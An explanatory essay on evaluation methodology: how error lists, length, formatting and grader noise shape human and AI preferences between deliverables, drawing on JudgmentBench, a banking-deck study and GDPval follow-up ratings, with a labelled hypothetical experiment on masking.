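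Writing up the errors takes only a few minutes once the checker has found them, but the checker has to know the reader to judge how serious they are. Each entry should give the location, the correct value and the consequence, as in "The table uses next year's forecast earnings of $46m instead of last year's $40m, so the client would overpay by $48m." The list should start with the most serious error, because ten spelling mistakes can look worse on a page than one wrong price.

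Scoring presentation requires a second person, but it takes much less time than checking facts because that person doesn't have to recheck the sources. Using a separate grader limits the halo effect. For example, a checker who has just found a wrong price may start to dislike the table it appears in. However, a grader who doesn't know the facts can't tell when a heading misleads or an important caveat is hard to find. The checker can help by naming two or three facts that the reader must not miss, and the presentation grader can then record how long it takes to find them.

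Separate marks also help explain an overall preference. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people who rated comments sentence by sentence agreed about equally with a human's and an AI model's. Asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI model's, 23.4% chose the human's, and 32.7% had no preference. The paper attributes the gap to style and structure. Substance may explain part of it, because people rated the AI model's suggested corrections slightly higher in six of seven surveys.

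Asking graders for an overall preference takes the least work of any step if they have already read both files. Graders can't account for errors that nobody found, and the list of known errors may influence them in ways that have little to do with the errors themselves, though evaluators can measure some of that influence.

### An invented test of masking

Suppose researchers collect 100 pairs of deliverables. In every pair, the more polished deliverable has a material error and the plainer one doesn't. Two groups of graders compare all the pairs, and each group prefers the polished deliverable in 55. Both groups then grade the pairs again, but one group first receives lists of the errors, while the control group doesn't.

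| | Polished deliverable preferred at first | Preferred the second time | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graders told of the errors | 55 | 20 | −35 |
| Control group | 55 | 50 | −5 |

Some people change their minds whenever anyone asks them to look again, so the researchers shouldn't attribute the whole fall of 35 to the error lists. Subtracting the control group's fall of 5 leaves 30. Masking therefore explains about 30 of the original 55 preferences, provided that graders would have caught the same errors in plain files. An experiment with stripped formatting could check that assumption.

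Tests of AI graders need a control group. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests AI models as reviewers of other models' reasoning, notes that models often change a judgment just because they are asked again. It therefore subtracts the changes that models make when asked to reconsider without new information.

Both groups must regrade all 100 pairs, including those in which they first chose the plainer deliverable. Suppose the control group drops the polished deliverable in 13 pairs and switches to it in 8, for a net fall of 5. Researchers who rechecked only the original 55 pairs would miss the 8 switches and record a fall of 13.

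The figure of 30 is uncertain for other reasons. With 100 verdicts in each group, the gap between 50 and 20 has a margin of error of about 13. Some of the control group's 5 switches may also have come from graders who spotted the error on a second reading, in which case the subtraction removes real cases of masking.

The 30% figure for comparisons decided by masking does not apply to professional comparisons in general, because the researchers chose only pairs in which the polished deliverable was the flawed one. If only a tenth of ordinary comparisons are like that, masking would decide about 3 in every 100.

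### The 20 preferences that remain

In 20 pairs, graders still choose the polished deliverable even though they know about its error, but they don't all have a good reason. Some may be counting on a quick fix, while others may like the colour scheme, disagree with the checker, or not want to admit that their first answer was wrong. Some verdicts are also random. If inattentive graders guessed on a tenth of the pairs, they would choose the polished deliverable in about 5 of those 10.

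To help separate these cases, the researchers could also ask each grader why they chose a file and which one they would give to a client who hasn't seen the error list. A grader who chose the polished file because its errors were quick to fix should switch, since the client won't know that anything needs fixing. The researchers could also show the same pairs and lists to new graders. If several of them still choose the polished file, it probably has something in its favour, though they might only share a taste for its design.

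### When the error list tells graders what to value

A grader who receives a list of errors may conclude that the researchers care about errors and want a different answer. The preference would then fall even if the errors didn't matter much to the grader.

Something like this may have happened in the translation study. Graders who saw the AI model's marks gave an average score of 76.7, compared with 81.8 from graders who started with a clean text. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks drew attention to the bad parts of each translation. But graders with the marks also recorded about three times as many errors, so their lower scores could have been a fair response to problems the others missed.

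A third group of graders could show how much of the effect comes from seeing any list of faults. Their lists would have the same length and format but contain only trivial slips in the polished deliverable, such as a misspelled street name. Suppose this group prefers the polished deliverable in 44 pairs, compared with the control group's 50. Then about 6 of the 30 switches come from seeing a list at all, and about 24 from learning of the material errors.

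The list should also cover presentation faults in both files. For the two memos, it would include the fact that Memo A puts its price in the last paragraph and doesn't show the calculation, along with how each fault could harm the reader. If the list included only Memo B's wrong earnings, graders might conclude that presentation shouldn't count.

### What JudgmentBench's lawyers rewarded

*JudgmentBench* gives evaluators a reason not to use only rubrics, even if comparisons are so open to influence. Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, assess AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. Each lawyer scored the work against a rubric on some tasks and compared pairs on others.

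Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions it received varied six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Yang and colleagues then tested how well each method recovered the intended order. A rank correlation of 1 means the method recovered the order perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the intended one.

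| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favour the higher level (rubric ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The 0.908 comes from pooling many lawyers' verdicts on each task, and individual lawyers were much less reliable. Pooling helps because each lawyer's small advantage over chance adds up. If 17 independent lawyers, roughly the number per task, were each right 67% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The rubrics had trouble because, about three-quarters of the time, a criterion gave the same points to work from two different levels.

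But the excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one, and the longer document was the intended winner in 99.3% of comparisons. Someone who always picked the longer document, without reading either, would have chosen the intended winner far more often than the lawyers did.

Format is less of a concern because the instructions for headings, tables and closing summaries were the same at all three levels. But longer documents have room for more headings and lists, and Yang and colleagues could predict the lawyers' choices somewhat better than chance from surface features such as headings, lists and word count.

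To see how much length mattered, they had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the weaker document in some pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 such pairs, having judged the original versions earlier. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is everything else, both in percentage points, then

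50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent document's original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 44% to 94%.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the longer, rewritten documents may have gained useful analysis, such as more of the risks a client needs to know about. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests AI graders in a way that separates a preference for length from a preference for useful content. One test pads an answer with filler, which adds length but not quality, and another compares a complete answer with a shortened one. All five AI graders could recognize the complete answer, but three also tended to prefer padding. Claude tended to prefer the version without it. Yang and colleagues' lawyers might also differ in whether they prefer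 padding.

*JudgmentBench* also didn't test whether comparisons reveal hidden errors, because the intended ranking depended on what Claude had been told to write, not on how many mistakes it made. When GPT-5.4 graded the same work with the rubrics, it took off an average of 1.9 points from intermediate work and 3.0 from excellent work for faults such as made-up or irrelevant material. If those deductions were right, the "excellent" documents were deeper but had more wrong with them. A lawyer who spends two minutes on a comparison is unlikely to find an invented citation. Comparisons may well be better for judging depth and persuasiveness, but someone needs to check the facts first.

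### Why not remove style statistically?

Some public rankings try to correct for style by estimating how much features such as length, headings and bold text raise a model's chance of winning, then subtracting that advantage. This correction counts features without measuring what they do for the reader. It treats Memo B's calculation table the same as a table added for show, so it removes the reward for both. Correcting for length has the same problem, because answers that cover more points tend to be longer, as *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found when it compared answers to the same question. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes from a French government website where people compare chatbots' answers. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the new ranking matched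 outside tests of ability no better than the old one. Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't tell from the votes whether the adjustment had removed bias or real quality, so they recommend publishing both rankings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier research in which attempts to remove length bias from the models that score AI answers often "overcorrect" and make results worse. Subtracting style also doesn't detect errors, so a wrong price in plain text would keep its full score.

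### Banking decks with and without their slides

Evaluators can also remove the presentation from the files and grade the text. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026) did this in September with 17 banking decks. They had built a system that adds financial calculations, slide templates and automatic checks to a small AI model, Qwen3.8-27B. AI graders compared the system's decks with decks that Qwen alone and the stronger Claude Opus had each written directly from a short prompt.

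The rubric gave 5 of its 100 points to visual quality and 20 to consistency and traceable figures. Each AI grader, playing a managing director, also had to say whether it would send the deck without changes. The grader had to answer no if the deck had a layout defect that a director would notice, an unverifiable figure, or a contradiction between pages. A deck could therefore lose only a point or two for a crooked chart and still be judged not ready to send.

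This is a reasonable way to treat presentation, because a bank would fix a crooked chart before a client saw it, even though the chart reveals little about which deck has the better analysis. Evaluators can't tell from the verdict alone whether a grader found a crooked chart or a contradiction in the figures, which is a good reason to read the five worst defects that each AI grader had to list.

For the text-only test, Gibert and colleagues removed the slides and traces of the template, such as footers and section codes. They set the visual quality score to zero, which left a maximum of 95 points. All five AI graders still rated the system's text above the same model's direct text on all 17 presentations, so good-looking slides can't explain the system's whole advantage. Length may have helped, since the system's text had a median of 4,996 words, compared with 2,061 for the direct text.

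The system's lead looks much bigger without the slides:

| | Full decks | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum score | 100 | 95 |
| AI graders | 7 | 5 |
| How they saw the competing versions | In separate sessions | Together in one session |
| Lead over the same model writing directly | 8.5 to 16.9 points | 20.4 to 33.6 points |
| Lead over Claude Opus writing directly | −2.1 to +4.3 points | −4.7 to +0.8 points |

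The system's lead probably grew in the text-only test because the graders saw the work differently, so the result doesn't show that the slides had been holding the system back. In the text-only test, graders read a weak version and a strong one side by side, which can exaggerate the contrast. In the full-deck test, they scored the versions in different sessions, and a grader can be stricter in one session than in another. The five-point difference in scale is too small to explain the change. So is the change of graders, because Claude Sonnet graded in both tests, and the margin it gave the system over the same model still rose from 13.6 points to 33.6. To measure what the slides contributed, Gibert and colleagues would have had to use the same sessions and groupings for both tests.

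The AI graders also disagreed widely about how good the decks were. Claude Sonnet gave the system's decks an average score of 75.5, while Qwen3.8-27B gave them 93.4. Three graders would each have sent 9 or 10 of the 17 decks without changes, and three others would have sent none. Differences between graders accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and differences between decks for only 14%.

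When Claude Opus graded the same decks twice, a deck's score could easily move by up to about 8 points, more than the whole allowance for visual quality. Claude Sonnet's average for another set of unchanged decks fell from 86.8 to 73.8 in five days, and Gibert and colleagues couldn't identify why. They recommend repeating the grading, using one grader with fixed settings for any comparison, and having human experts check some of the decks. No bankers had rated these decks, so it isn't known which AI graders were closest to a real director's judgment.

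### A losing deliverable may still be usable

Losing a comparison doesn't make a deliverable unusable, as the follow-up ratings of GPT-5's losing GDPval files show. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the experts four ratings to choose from:

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis | About 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use but not dangerous | About 26% |
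| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's was stronger | About 48% |
| Model better | The new grader disagreed with the original verdict | About 23% |

The 26% and 48% follow from the other published figures, including the 29% for bad and catastrophic together. About 62% (48 ÷ 77) of the ratings that agreed GPT-5 had lost still called its work usable, so a loss usually meant only that the human had done better. A company that needs a quick internal summary might accept many of the losing files. A hospital would care more about the 3% rated catastrophic, because one wrong diagnosis could outweigh the time saved on a hundred good summaries.

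The 23% is another sign of how noisy a single preference is, and it may be too low. The new graders could see from the option's wording that a colleague had already preferred the human's work, which could have made them reluctant to disagree.

Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report the same ratings for the comparisons that GPT-5 won, so these figures leave out any errors that graders missed in the winning files. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model's work is safe to use should have experts check and rate the winning files too.
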